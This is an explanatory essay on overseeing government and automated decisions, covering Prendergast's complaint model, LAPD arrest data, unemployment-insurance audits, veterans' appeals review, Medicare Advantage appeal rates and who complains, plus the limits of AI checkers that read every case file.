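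### Why officials give in

In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (2003), the economist Canice Prendergast examines how this silence affects officials. In his model, an official decides whether to give a client a benefit that the client is equally likely to deserve or not. The official receives a signal about whether the client deserves it. The signal is right with probability q, and she can raise q by working harder. The client knows whether he deserves the benefit and can complain after the decision.

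The official's superior then chooses the probability of investigating, which can differ between refusals that drew a complaint and decisions that nobody challenged. An investigation always reveals whether the decision was right. If it was wrong, the superior reverses it and the official incurs a penalty D, perhaps the loss of a job.

The client wants the benefit whether or not he deserves it, just as a guilty suspect wants an acquittal as much as an innocent one does. He says nothing if he gets it by mistake. He also says nothing if the official rightly refuses him, since an investigation would only confirm the refusal and complaining takes a little effort. He complains only when he deserved the benefit and didn't get it.

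Take 1,000 cases, half of them deserving, with officials who are right 80% of the time:

| | Client deserves the benefit | Client does not deserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Official grants it | 400, correct | 100, wrong, and the client stays silent |
| Official refuses it | 100, wrong, and the client may complain | 400, correct |

If all 100 clients in the bottom left corner complain, the superior knows which cases those errors are in. The other 100 errors are among 500 grants, and nothing distinguishes them from the correct ones. Prendergast's main numerical example assumes that correcting an error is worth 1 and that investigating a type of case with probability r costs r²/2. A superior who thinks only about correcting errors then sets r equal to the chance that such a case is wrong, so she investigates every complaint and 20% of the grants.

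An official who is 80% sure that a client is undeserving is still safer granting the benefit. If she refuses, there is a 20% chance that she is wrong, in which case the client complains and the superior investigates, so her expected penalty is 0.2D. If she grants it, there is an 80% chance that she is wrong, but the superior checks only one grant in five, so her expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.2 × D, or 0.16D.

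More accurate officials are also tempted to grant every claim. With these investigation costs, the expected penalty is (1 − q)D for refusing and q(1 − q)D for granting, which is smaller whenever q is below 1. (With other costs, the superior may inspect enough grants to remove the temptation.) If every official gave in, all 1,000 clients would get the benefit. Errors would rise from 200 to 500 while complaints fell from 100 to zero, so a legislator who judged the office by complaints would conclude that it had stopped making mistakes.

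### How agencies keep officials honest

The superior can restore honesty by making a refusal no riskier for the official than a wrongful grant. If she investigates a share r_c of complaints and a share r_g of grants, the official will refuse an undeserving client when (1 − q) × r_c is no greater than q × r_g. When q is 0.8, she can investigate complaints at up to four times the rate of grants. Under her original plan, the rate for complaints was five times as high.

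Prendergast predicts four distortions as a result:

- The agency ignores some valid complaints. In the example, the best the superior can do is to investigate about 95% of them.
- It inspects more unchallenged decisions than their error rate would justify, about 24% of grants instead of 20%.
- It takes longer to decide, because more time makes the official surer and a surer official has less to fear from refusing. At 90% accuracy, the advantage of giving in shrinks from 0.04D to 0.01D.
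- Its oversight leans against clients. About 571 of the 1,000 end up with the benefit, compared with 580 under the original plan.

The agency now carries out about 214 investigations instead of 200 but corrects 119 errors instead of 120.

The changes are small here because the officials are good at their jobs. If they were right only 53% of the time, the superior would ignore about 30% of valid complaints. Prendergast finds this odd pattern throughout the model. The less competent the official, the more complaints against her the agency disregards, because she has more to fear from each refusal. If officials are right even less often, the superior is better off abandoning the penalty. Officials then make no effort, but they also have no reason to give in, so the superior can go back to investigating every complaint. Prendergast (2016) goes further in *Bureaucratic Responses*, claiming that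 bureaucracies ignore their clients' most credible complaints.

An agency that ignores valid complaints may therefore be doing its best in a difficult position, or it may be lazy or protecting its staff. A client who gets no reply cannot tell which. Prendergast says that the model does not excuse every inefficiency.

Agencies decide who gets a benefit or pays a fine because people cannot be trusted to decide this for themselves, and the same people cannot be trusted to report mistakes that favour them. If clients reported mistakes in both directions, complaints would reveal every error and officials would not be tempted to give in to clients. But clients that honest would hardly need an official, since they could take the benefit only when they deserved it.

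An important exception is a lenient mistake that harms someone else who knows about it, as when police fail to arrest a burglar and the householder complains. Prendergast's model fits best where the losers are unaware of the mistake or too scattered to protest, as taxpayers are when an agency pays someone too much.

### What a complaint should cost

In the example, complaints were informative because undeserving clients stayed quiet. Prendergast notes that this requires complaining to be neither too burdensome nor too easy. If it is too burdensome, nobody complains. If the burden is very small compared with the possible gain, everyone who is refused complains, and the superior learns nothing from a complaint that she didn't know from the refusal. In the model, even a tiny burden keeps undeserving clients quiet, because investigations are never wrong and so a false complaint always fails.

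Real reviewers do make mistakes, so the cost matters more. Suppose that each refusal is worth $200 to the client, that a valid complaint succeeds half the time and that a false one succeeds one time in ten. A valid complaint is then worth $100 to the person making it, and a false one is worth $20. What the superior learns depends on where the cost of complaining falls:

- Below $20, all 500 clients with a refusal complain. The valid share, meaning the share of complaints that point to a real error, is 20%, exactly the error rate among refusals.
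- Between $20 and $100, only the 100 clients with a valid case complain, and the valid share is 100%.
- Above $100, nobody complains, although the 100 errors are still there.

The gap between $20 and $100 exists only because reviewers can usually tell good complaints from bad ones. If both kinds succeeded equally often, no cost of complaining could separate them. A higher cost would leave only the people with the most at stake, who may be no more truthful than the rest.

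Complaining is also harder for some clients than for others. A form that takes an accountant ten minutes may take someone with poor eyesight and no printer a whole day. Any fixed fee or form will therefore deter some people with a valid case and let through others without one. An agency that finds the right balance may not keep it for long, because AI tools that write complaints reduce the effort for everyone.

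### Drive and wave

The best evidence that officials respond to complaints in this way comes from the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD). In 1997, the public learned of serious crimes by members of an anti-gang squad in the Rampart district. The department responded in 1998 by requiring an internal investigation of every complaint against an officer. Prendergast (2021) studied the aftermath in *Drive and Wave*.

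Complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 9,244 in 2000. Investigations averaged nearly nine months in 1999, and an officer could not get a promotion or transfer while one was open. The department removed about 13 officers a year for misconduct before the rule and dismissed 60 in 1998. In a 1999 survey, 80% of officers said they feared punishment for an honest mistake.

In November 2002, an outside monitor warned that the backlog had almost brought the system to a standstill. Five days later, the department let commanding officers dismiss complaints they considered minor or frivolous. It did not publicise the change. The department upheld 3,256 complaints in the first half of 2002 and 916 in the first half of 2006.

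Arrests moved in the opposite direction to the risk. The ratio of arrests to crimes fell by 40% between 1998 and 2002 and was back at its 1998 level by 2006. Officers had started cruising past trouble instead of getting out of the car, a habit they called "drive and wave". After 2002, they got out more often. Recorded stops of drivers and pedestrians rose from about 587,000 in 2002 to 869,000 in 2004, and the use of force per serious crime rose by more than a third.

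Prendergast compared the LAPD with the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, which polices neighbouring areas and did not change its complaints system. The Sheriff's Department's ratio of arrests to crimes varied by no more than 4% over the same years. The ratio also changed little at nine sheriff's stations surrounded by LAPD territory, so it is hard to attribute the LAPD's changes to a citywide change in crime. The reversal in 2002 is especially persuasive, because a backlog caused it and the public knew nothing about it. The scandal may have contributed to the earlier fall, although arrests did not drop sharply until 2000, about two years after the worst of the publicity.

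All this is strong evidence that officials avoid acts that provoke complaints when complaints endanger their careers. It is weaker evidence about whether the avoided acts were good ones, since some of the missing arrests would have been wrongful and some of the missing stops would have been harassment. Homicides in the LAPD's area rose by 49% between 1998 and 2002 while those in the sheriff's area did not change, which suggests that the avoidance harmed residents. But homicides had been falling faster in the LAPD's area beforehand, and Prendergast found no clear effect on crime overall.

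There is less evidence for the more detailed prediction that arrests would fall most for offences without a victim to complain, as they should if victims' complaints keep officers working. Drug arrests fell by 40% and other arrests by 34%, and a comparison of individual police stations showed no strong pattern. Prendergast's explanation is that victims had little influence over officers to begin with. Only nine of the 71 neglect-of-duty complaints that the department upheld in early 2005 concerned a failure to investigate properly. When a burglar isn't caught, the victim cannot easily tell whether the police did a poor job or had no leads.

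The change in 2002 also resembles the first predicted distortion, since the department began to ignore complaints and its officers went back to making arrests. But the department was trying to clear a backlog, and it does not seem to have dismissed only frivolous cases. In the final quarters of 2006, 2007 and 2008, it upheld none of 150 complaints of racial profiling and 8 of 821 complaints of unauthorised force, compared with 274 of 315 reports of avoidable car accidents, which usually came from inside the department. Although many of the public's complaints may have been impossible to prove, these figures fit a department that was ignoring complaints at least as well as one that had found the right balance.

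### When software decides

Prendergast's officials approve doubtful claims to avoid complaints because they have something to lose. Software has nothing to lose, so D is zero in the model, and the superior can investigate every complaint without making the software more likely to approve such claims. When the penalty was removed for human officials, they stopped making an effort. A program applies the same rule with or without a penalty, although the effort of the people who built it still matters. In this respect, complaints should work better against software than against police officers.

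Fear of complaints can deter officials from making errors even when nobody complains, but a program has no such fear and will send the same wrong demand to the next person unless somebody changes it.

Automation also weakens one of the four conditions for learning. Lupia and McCubbins point out that an agency with a limited budget and staff has to choose what to pursue, so Congress can learn something from the fact that the agency acted at all. When a clerk needed an hour to prepare a demand for repayment, the agency would seldom have pursued a $15 debt on weak evidence. If software can prepare and send the demand for a few cents, its arrival no longer shows that anyone thought the case worth pursuing.

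People do not report errors in their favour, whether an official or a machine made the decision. A driver whom the camera misses will not report herself, and a claimant whom the computer overpays has the same reason to keep quiet as one whom a clerk overpays. To count these errors, somebody has to check decisions that nobody has challenged.

The people who run the software may also be tempted to give in, because they have careers to protect. They can choose how strong the evidence must be before the system refuses a claim, and this affects thousands of cases at once. Suppose one setting produces 100 wrong refusals and 100 wrong approvals, while a more lenient one produces 50 wrong refusals and 300 wrong approvals. A manager whose superiors count complaints will prefer the lenient setting, which halves complaints but raises total errors from 200 to 350. If superiors count the money saved instead,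 the manager may prefer a setting much harsher than either and accept the complaints.

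## The case for checking decisions directly

Police patrols can find errors that a count of complaints or of money saved leaves out. Lawyers who study agencies with huge caseloads have recommended patrols for half a century because they doubt that complaints provide adequate oversight.

### Why appeals reach too few decisions

The law professor Jerry Mashaw made this argument in *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), a book about the US Social Security Administration's disability programme. Examiners in state offices decide whether applicants are too disabled to work. Applicants they refuse can eventually appeal to an administrative law judge, who works for the agency but decides independently, and then to the federal courts. Lawyers who wanted fairer decisions had concentrated on these appeals, which Mashaw called a "sure instinct for the capillary" (quoted in Greenberg, 1984, *Mashaw, Bureaucratic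 Justice*). Most claims never reached a judge, so even perfect hearings would have left most of the agency's errors in place. Mashaw wanted managers to make the examiners' own decisions more accurate and consistent.

The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, had already urged them in 1973 to adopt statistical quality assurance, drawing on Mashaw's earlier work (*Improving the Quality of Mass Justice*, The Regulatory Review, 2022).

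Better checking also seemed well worth the cost. Mashaw (1980), in *How Much of What Quality?*, put the average value of a disability claim at about $30,000 and the cost of deciding one at less than $500. A reform that made one more decision in a hundred correct would avoid $300 of error per claim, enough to justify spending 60% more on administration. Yet the office that ran the hearings checked its judges' work timidly. Its reviewers noted only fairly clear errors, looked at awards when it was too late to correct them, and did not send mistakes back to the judges who had made them.

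Greenberg, an administrative law judge in the same programme, thought Mashaw's book dangerous because Mashaw trusted managers too much and legal safeguards too little. He also disputed the facts. Appeals were no longer rare, since by 1982 the judges faced about 320,000 requests for hearings and were awarding benefits in more than half of their cases. And one appeal could govern thousands of similar claims if the agency published its appeal rulings as binding precedents.

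Precedent is a good answer to the complaint that an appeal corrects only one case. But Greenberg also reported that individual judges reversed between 10% and 90% of the refusals before them, which suggests that the result depended heavily on the judge. Precedents also develop only on questions that somebody appeals. Applicants don't appeal awards they should not have received, and the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, notes that the government cannot appeal a judge's award either. Social Security fills part of this gap by patrolling. It automatically reviews half of the state examiners' awards before they take effect.

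### Testing software before it decides

Automation is a second reason to inspect decisions directly. *Technological Due Process* (Citron 2008) argues that programmers inevitably change rules when they turn them into code. When a programmer changes a rule by accident, people outside the agency get no chance to comment, as they would on a proposed rule. A hearing may not expose the change either. Citron cites research showing that people tend to defer to automated systems, so a hearing officer may accept the computer's answer without checking how it was produced.

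Part of her remedy is to replace adversarial justice, in which the claimant has to find the mistake and argue it, with an inquisitorial form of quality control, in which officials look for mistakes themselves. They would test the software before using it and make it keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), a later article on the same problem, describes benefit systems that cut people off without explanation and had no audit trails from which anyone could reconstruct the reason.

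Suppose a law gives a benefit to everyone aged 65 or over, and a programmer writes "over 65". A test with an imaginary claimant aged exactly 65 would reveal the error in seconds. Without the test, the program would refuse every real 65-year-old until one of them objected and an official understood why. Testing therefore works best against the errors that automation spreads fastest. But it covers only the situations that the testers think of, and it cannot show whether the income records the program will later receive are correct. Somebody has to examine real decisions to find that out.

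### What 1,000 files can show

An audit sample is a random selection of decisions that somebody re-examines to estimate how often the whole set is wrong. If a share p of n sampled decisions is wrong, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With a sample of 1,000 decisions and an error rate of 5%, the margin is 1.35 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 3.65% and 6.35%. The formula does not include the total number of decisions the agency made, because each file drawn at random has the same 5% chance of being wrong however many others there are. A correction for small populations would reduce the margin to 1.34 points if the agency had made 100,000 decisions, and would not visibly change it if the agency had made 100 million.

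Sampling therefore takes less time per decision made as the agency grows. If a thorough check takes five hours, checking 1,000 files takes less than three working years, compared with the 93 needed to glance at all ten million decisions.

Complaints cannot provide the same estimate. Suppose an agency that makes ten million decisions receives 10,000 valid complaints. If one wronged person in 50 complains, the agency has made 500,000 errors, or 5%. If one in two complains, it has made 20,000, or 0.2%. The 10,000 complaints are consistent with both rates, and neither rate includes the errors that Prendergast's clients kept quiet about because they gained from them.

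Complaints can reveal rare errors that a random sample would miss. Suppose a program confuses people who share a name and a date of birth, and gets 1 decision in 100,000 wrong as a result. A sample of 1,000 decisions has about a 1% chance of including such a case, and auditors would need to check about 300,000 for a 95% chance. But among ten million decisions, the error would affect 100 people. If each has only a one in ten chance of complaining, the agency is almost certain to hear from at least one of them.

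A clean sample can also reassure people too much. Auditors who find nothing wrong in 1,000 files can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 0.3%, which still allows for up to 30,000 wrong decisions out of ten million. They can look harder at the kinds of case they suspect, but they first need a reason for suspicion, and often that will be a complaint.

### How the United States audits unemployment insurance

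American unemployment insurance has a working patrol that covers refusals as well as payments. States run the insurance under federal rules, and the Benefit Accuracy Measurement programme has data on paid claims from 1988 and on denied claims from 2001. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* explains the method, and the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) gives the current sample sizes and deadlines:

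1. Each week, the state lists the payments it has made and the claims it has denied. It separates denials for low past earnings, denials for the way the job ended, and denials for other reasons, such as not looking for work.
2. Software draws a random sample from each list, normally nine payments (seven in the ten smallest states) and three denials of each type. Over a year, this comes to 480 or 360 payments and 150 denials of each type.
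3. An investigator reconstructs each claim. She tries to reach the claimant, contacts employers, and may ask a doctor, school or union for information. For a payment, she checks everything that affected eligibility that week. For a denial, she checks only the type of issue on which the state based it.
4. She records whether the decision was right and, if not, what caused the error, who was responsible and what the agency had already done about it. States are supposed to finish 95% of payment cases and 85% of denial cases within 90 days.
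5. The department weights the results by the number of claims each week and calculates error rates with 95% margins.

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement B*, a filing that justifies the survey, gives these results for denials in the year to June 2023:

| Reason for denial | Denials | Files checked | Wrongly denied | Wrongly denied and not yet corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past earnings too low | 1,430,307 | 7,469 | 11.26% (± 0.78) | 9.58% |
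| How the job ended | 1,406,929 | 7,719 | 11.05% (± 0.65) | 9.36% |
| Other conditions | 3,296,361 | 7,726 | 12.94% (± 0.69) | 10.79% |

Checking fewer than 23,000 files thus revealed about 743,000 wrong denials. The last column leaves out denials that the agency corrected or an appeal reversed before the investigator finished. About 624,000 remained, so the ordinary remedies had fixed only about 16% of the wrong denials by then. Some claimants will have won their appeals later, but an agency relying on appeals would have known about few of these errors at that stage.

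Payment audits find errors that almost nobody would report. For the year to June 2025, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity* puts overpayments at $4.55 billion, or 12.65% of the total paid, and underpayments at $179 million. Overpayments, which recipients had a reason to keep quiet about, were therefore about 25 times as large as underpayments.

A sample can also show where errors come from. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke 2025), a brief for the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights advocacy group, reports that about 35% of Georgia's denials for low earnings were wrong. Incorrect wage records accounted for 98% of the errors auditors found in these denials. A claimant who appealed could have had her own record corrected, but would not have known that thousands of others had the same problem.

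State figures are much less precise than national ones. Georgia's 35% came from 146 files and has a margin of error of nearly nine points. Delaware finished only nine of its 155 cases on low earnings and found no wrong denials among them. The department's table therefore lists its error rate as zero, with a margin of zero, but finding no errors in nine files is consistent with a true rate as high as 28%. Investigators across the country also completed about half of the denial cases without interviewing the claimant, who might have known something missing from the records.

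The direct checks stopped when the system was under exceptional strain. The states suspended sampling for part of 2020 because of the pandemic, and O'Rourke notes that the denial audits reported no data for 2021.

The errors have also persisted through two decades of measurement. According to O'Rourke, the rate of wrong denials has mostly stayed between 10% and 15% since 2011. The overpayment rate was higher in 2025 than in 2004, although the department changed its definition in between. States correct the wrong denials in the sample when the law allows, but to address the hundreds of thousands outside it, they have to find the cause and change their practice. States learn from the audit that they have a problem and may find clues to its cause, but the audit gives nobody a personal stake in fixing it.

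### When review changes nothing

The Board of Veterans' Appeals decides appeals from veterans after the Department of Veterans Affairs refuses them benefits. For nearly 15 years it ran a quality review that avoided two of the weaknesses Mashaw had criticised at Social Security. The Board checked decisions before issuing them and told the responsible judge about any mistake.

The programme selected 5–10% of judges' draft opinions at random for review by a team of full-time lawyers. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo so that she could correct the draft. Random selection created a natural experiment, because the reviewed drafts were on average no harder or weaker than the rest. In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019), Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues used nearly 600,000 cases to compare what happened to the two groups afterwards.

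Ho and colleagues found that the review had no appreciable effect on appeals by veterans or on reversals by the federal court that hears their appeals. If the review worked, both should have fallen, because veterans whose cases went through it would have had less reason to appeal and the court would have found fewer errors. The large number of cases makes it unlikely that the study missed a substantial benefit.

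The Board had been reporting that 94% of its decisions were accurate, a figure Ho and colleagues judged inaccurate. Co-author David Ames called it "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems", according to Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans* (2019), and said the lawyers who produced it could have been working to reduce errors instead.

The programme was supposed to both measure accuracy and prevent reversals, and these aims conflicted. Each error the lawyers recorded might have saved a veteran an appeal, but it also lowered the accuracy rate. A narrow definition of error therefore made the Board look better than a thorough search would have. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion article based partly on interviews with senior officials, describes similar confusion about the purpose of quality assurance at three federal agencies.

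This is the best evidence against the optimistic view of patrols, and it comes from a fair test of one programme. It does not rule out every benefit, because if the prospect of review had made judges more careful with all their drafts, both groups would have improved and comparing them would have shown no difference. It is also weak evidence about audits that look for a faulty rule or database, as the unemployment audits can, instead of improving one opinion at a time. But it does show that random selection, expert reviewers and timely feedback are not enough if the reviewers look for the wrong things.

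### Who decides what counts as an error

A complainant chooses what to complain about, but in a patrol the agency under inspection often decides what the inspectors will look for. In a later report on the veterans' Board, GAO found that the Board's reviewers were checking a random sample each month for errors that the Board itself had defined. The Board had not fully assessed what caused the common errors.

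The error rate in California's unemployment audits depends heavily on what counts as an error. In the 2023 results, based on 134 files, 97% of the state's denials for low earnings contained some kind of error. In most of those cases the claimant would have been denied anyway. For instance, the state might have wrongly skipped a second look at her more recent wages, but those wages were also too low. About 26% of the denials had the wrong outcome, and 20% were wrong and still uncorrected. An official could use the same files to claim that the state got almost every denial wrong or that it got four in five right.

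Official targets can make one kind of error count for more than another. Federal law sets programmes a target of keeping improper payments below 10%, and the U.S. Department of Labor applies this to unemployment insurance using audits of paid claims. Wrong denials do not enter the rate, and the department puts no dollar value on them. Suppose a state has 100 doubtful claims, half of them valid. Paying them all adds 50 overpayments to its official rate, while refusing them all wrongs 50 people and improves the rate. A patrol whose target leaves out wrong denials can push an agency towards refusing claims, just as counting complaints can push it towards giving in.

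Some cases have no clear right answer. Mashaw pointed out that disability is a matter of degree, while the decision has to be yes or no. Two careful examiners may disagree about a 55-year-old with high blood pressure and a bad back without either having made a mistake. He argued that errors in such cases do little social harm, because the claimant is close to the legal line either way, and that they are expensive to detect. He therefore saw some sense in looking mainly for clear errors. But an agency that decides for itself which errors are clear can raise its score by counting fewer of them.

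Inspectors may also check only whether a decision followed the agency's instructions. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income. This method was unlawful, but inspectors checking only for compliance could have passed any demand that applied it correctly. It would help if outsiders defined what counts as an error. It would also help to publish error rates under several definitions, as the U.S. Labor Department already does for denials.

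### AI that reads every file

Much of the old case against patrols was about cost. A language model can now compare a case file with the rules for far less than an investigator's pay. If each file cost ten cents to check, checking ten million would cost $1 million. Overseers could review every file instead of a sample, so an error that occurs in 1 decision in 100,000 would no longer be missed simply because no one had opened the file.

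Having a model read every decision, however, creates new work for the people who must review what it flags. Suppose 5% of ten million decisions are wrong, and the model flags 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. It would flag 450,000 real errors and 475,000 correct decisions. If a person needed an hour to settle each flag, the agency would need more than 500 full-time reviewers. The model would flag about 90 of the rare error's 100 victims, but nobody would notice them among hundreds of thousands of other flags unless somebody grouped the cases by cause.

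Agencies are not well organised for continuous checking. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed officials at six German public bodies about how they supervise digital projects. Specialist units, such as those for data protection, usually stepped in when a project started or changed, and oversight largely ended once they had approved it. AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, would produce far too many events for these units to handle one by one. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the departments using the agents must help supervise them, with some central control.

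The officials also said that staff outside the digital units already had heavy workloads and tended to see new oversight duties as a burden. The researchers recruited these six people through a course on AI, so they cannot represent the public sector, and they were describing existing arrangements, not a trial of continuous oversight. Still, their account suggests that people who can act on what the software finds will be scarce. The Labor Department's rules of December 2025 still rely on a few cases a week and on investigators who make enquiries.

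A checker may also share the errors of the system it checks if both use the same model, learned from the same past decisions, or follow the same mistaken reading of the law. In the example, a checker that misses one error in ten at random leaves 50,000 undetected. If it cannot detect half of the errors because it shares their cause, and misses a tenth of the rest, it leaves 275,000. The agency might then take the agreement between the two systems as confirmation. A human reviewer may not solve the problem because, as Citron warned, she may defer to both.

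A small human audit can reveal whether the checker shares the system's mistakes. If the checker's misses were random, a random sample of 1,000 files it had passed would contain five or six errors, compared with about 30 if it shared half of the system's mistakes. The auditors would have to gather the evidence afresh without seeing the checker's answer. Machine reading therefore makes a careful random sample more valuable, because auditors need the sample to tell whether the reading can be trusted.

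Even an independent checker is limited to what is in the file. In Georgia, a model that compared each denial with the state's wage records would have approved many wrong denials, because the records were wrong. In 1991, the Labor Department tried replacing investigators' face-to-face interviews with telephone calls in four states. Calls cut the cost by about half. They found almost the same rate of overpayment in one state, but only 60% as much in the other three. Reading the file without contacting anyone costs even less, but it leaves out the claimant, who may be the only person who knows that an employer never reported her wages.

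## Who learns of a wrong automated decision, and who complains

A claimant who is denied because her employer never reported her wages can sound the alarm only if she realises the denial was a mistake and contests it. McCubbins and Schwartz expected injured people, or groups acting for them, to do this often enough to guide Congress. Mashaw doubted that appeals would ever reach most of an agency's errors. Part of this disagreement is about facts, and researchers have measured in several settings how often people complain.

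### From a wrong decision to a complaint

In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat divide the path from an injury to a dispute into naming (recognising that something has harmed you), blaming (holding somebody responsible) and claiming (asking for a remedy). They describe all three as subjective, unstable and incomplete. A woman whose benefit stops might assume that she filled in a form wrongly, and blame the agency only after a neighbour mentions the same problem.

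Suppose an agency makes ten million automated decisions and 2% of them wrongly harm somebody:

| | Share of the row above | People |
|---|---|---|
| Receive a wrong decision | 2% | 200,000 |
| Notice that something is wrong (naming) | 50% | 100,000 |
| Hold the agency responsible (blaming) | 25% | 25,000 |
| Complain (claiming) | 20% | 5,000 |

Only 5% of the people who notice an error complain about it. The complaint rate, meaning the share of all wrongly treated people who complain, is 2.5%, or one complaint for every 40 errors. Spread evenly, these complaints come to 11 or 12 letters per House district. If one in a thousand people with correct decisions also complains, the agency receives another 9,800 letters, and only about a third of all the letters concern a real error.

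These shares are invented, but they show why complaint counts are hard to interpret. If the agency wrote clearer letters and three-quarters of victims noticed the error instead of half, complaints would rise to 7,500 with no more errors than before. If it made the appeal form so long that half of the complainants gave up, complaints would fall to 2,500, and a legislator might think the agency had improved.

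Surveys of victims can fill in only part of the table. Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981) point out in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts* that even a well-designed survey cannot record many of the injuries that people never perceive. A driver can tell an interviewer what she did about a wrong fine, but a claimant who doesn't know that her benefit is $12 a month too low cannot report it. Complaint rates from surveys therefore tend to leave out the 100,000 people in the example who never noticed, which makes alarms look more sensitive than they are.

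### How many people complain

Keith Anderson, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, analysed surveys of consumer fraud victims from 2005, 2011 and 2017. About 45% of victims complained to someone other than family and friends, according to the abstract in Public Citizen's *New study confirms that few consumers complain to government agencies*, and most of those went to someone who might return their money. Thirty per cent of victims complained to the seller or manufacturer, and about 12% to a bank, card company or other payment firm. Fewer than 3% complained to any government body. Including the Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that takes complaints about companies, raises the figure to 4.8%.

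The rate also depended heavily on the type of fraud. Around 20% of people cheated by a debt-relief scheme complained to the government or the Bureau, compared with less than 1% of those who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product. At those rates, an official who ranked the two problems by complaints would think them equally common if each drew 1,000, even though the complaints would represent about 5,000 victims of debt-relief schemes and more than 100,000 victims of weight-loss fraud.

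People are probably more willing to appeal against an official decision than to report a fraud. A successful appeal against a fine, for example, cancels it. By contrast, Grosz and Raval (2023), in *Hassle Costs and Consumers' Voice*, observe that a fraud victim may gain little from telling the government, because her complaint has no clear connection to getting her money back.

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that the US government pays to cover older and disabled people. They usually require prior authorization for expensive treatments, meaning the insurer must approve the treatment beforehand. Insurers increasingly use AI to review these requests, although the published figures do not separate automated decisions from human ones. In 2024, insurers refused all or part of 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests, according to KFF, a US health-policy research organisation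 (*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, 2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, up from 7.5% in 2019.

These patients had advantages that the driver with a wrong fine lacks. They knew about the refusal, a doctor had already said they needed the treatment, and the doctor could appeal for them. Even so, nearly nine in ten refusals went unchallenged. Some of those refusals were correct, so the figure does not mean that nine in ten wronged patients kept quiet.

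Federal audits of unemployment insurance come closer to measuring what happens to people an agency has wronged. In the audits for the year to June 2023, states had corrected only about 16% of wrong denials by the time the auditors finished. This figure is also an imperfect measure of how many people complain, since it leaves out appeals that were still pending or had failed and includes mistakes the agency found on its own.

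### Why successful appeals do not reveal the error rate

Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly reversed their refusals in 80.7% of the 2024 appeals. This rate covers only refusals that were appealed, so we can't infer from it what share of all refusals were wrong.

About 380,500 of the roughly 471,500 appeals succeeded, overturning 9.3% of all refusals. Nobody reviewed the other 3.6 million refusals. Based on the appeals alone, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.3%, if all the unreviewed ones were correct, to 97.8%, if none were.

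The complaint rate is just as uncertain. If 5% of unchallenged refusals were wrong, insurers wronged about 562,000 patients, and more than two-thirds of them appealed successfully. If unchallenged refusals were wrong as often as challenged ones, insurers wronged 3.3 million patients, and fewer than one in eight appealed successfully. These figures could therefore be used to defend or criticize fire-alarm oversight, depending on the error rate assumed for unchallenged refusals.

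The usual reason for caution about appeal success rates is that people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The figures for traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, fit this explanation. In 2022, patients and providers appealed 1.5% of refusals for certain medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals. For ambulance transport, they appealed 19.6% and won 26.3%. Appeals therefore overturned about 5% of all the ambulance refusals and only 1% of the equipment refusals, although the equipment decisions look more than twice as bad when judged by success rates.

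In 2024, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate, 1.6% of refusals, and the lowest reversal rate, 51%, of any insurer in KFF's comparison. If few appeals meant strong appeals, its reversal rate would have been the highest. CVS Health had the highest appeal rate, 19.9%, and California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six-Year High* reports that it reversed more than 90% of the refusals that were appealed. Kaiser is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals, but the comparison shows that nobody can correct a reversal rate simply by assuming that patients who did not appeal had weaker cases.

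A reversal does not always mean the first decision was a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. In that case, the insurer made a reasonable decision on the file it had, even though the patient was entitled to the treatment all along.

Reversal rates also depend on who will review the case next. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers non-urgent requests to the largest insurers in 2025. These insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans (for people on low incomes) and 43% in plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two programmes. Government inspectors have suggested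 that insurers examine appeals more carefully when they expect this review. The lower figure for Medicaid may therefore reflect weaker appeals, better first decisions or less careful handling of appeals.

The 2025 figures come from a new rule that requires insurers to publish the share of appeals that succeed, but not the number they receive. An insurer that reports a success rate of zero may have rejected every appeal or received none, and readers cannot work out how many patients did not appeal.

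Reviewing a random sample of unappealed refusals could narrow the range between 9.3% and 97.8%. A sample of 1,000 files would reduce the uncertainty to about three percentage points either way.

### Who stays silent

An overseer can't reliably use complaints to see where problems are worst if some people are more likely to complain than others. In Anderson's surveys, better-educated victims complained more, while age made no clear difference. Latino victims complained less than others, although the differences among ethnic groups as a whole were not statistically significant.

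Devesh Raval made a more direct comparison using nine FTC cases against companies that had cheated their customers. The agency knew who had lost money in each case, so Raval did not have to rely on victims to remember or recognise the fraud. As Grosz and Raval summarise the result, victims in heavily Black and Latino areas were about half as likely to complain as victims in heavily white areas. If two such areas had 1,000 victims each, and 4% of those in the white area complained, the agency would receive 40 complaints from the white area and 20 from the other. An official who saw only these complaints would conclude that the fraud was twice as common in the white area.

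An obvious remedy is to make complaining easier. The FTC did this on 22 October 2020, when it replaced its online complaint form with one that had fewer steps and asked only questions relevant to the case. The agency had not announced the change in advance, so Grosz and Raval could compare complaints just before and just after it.

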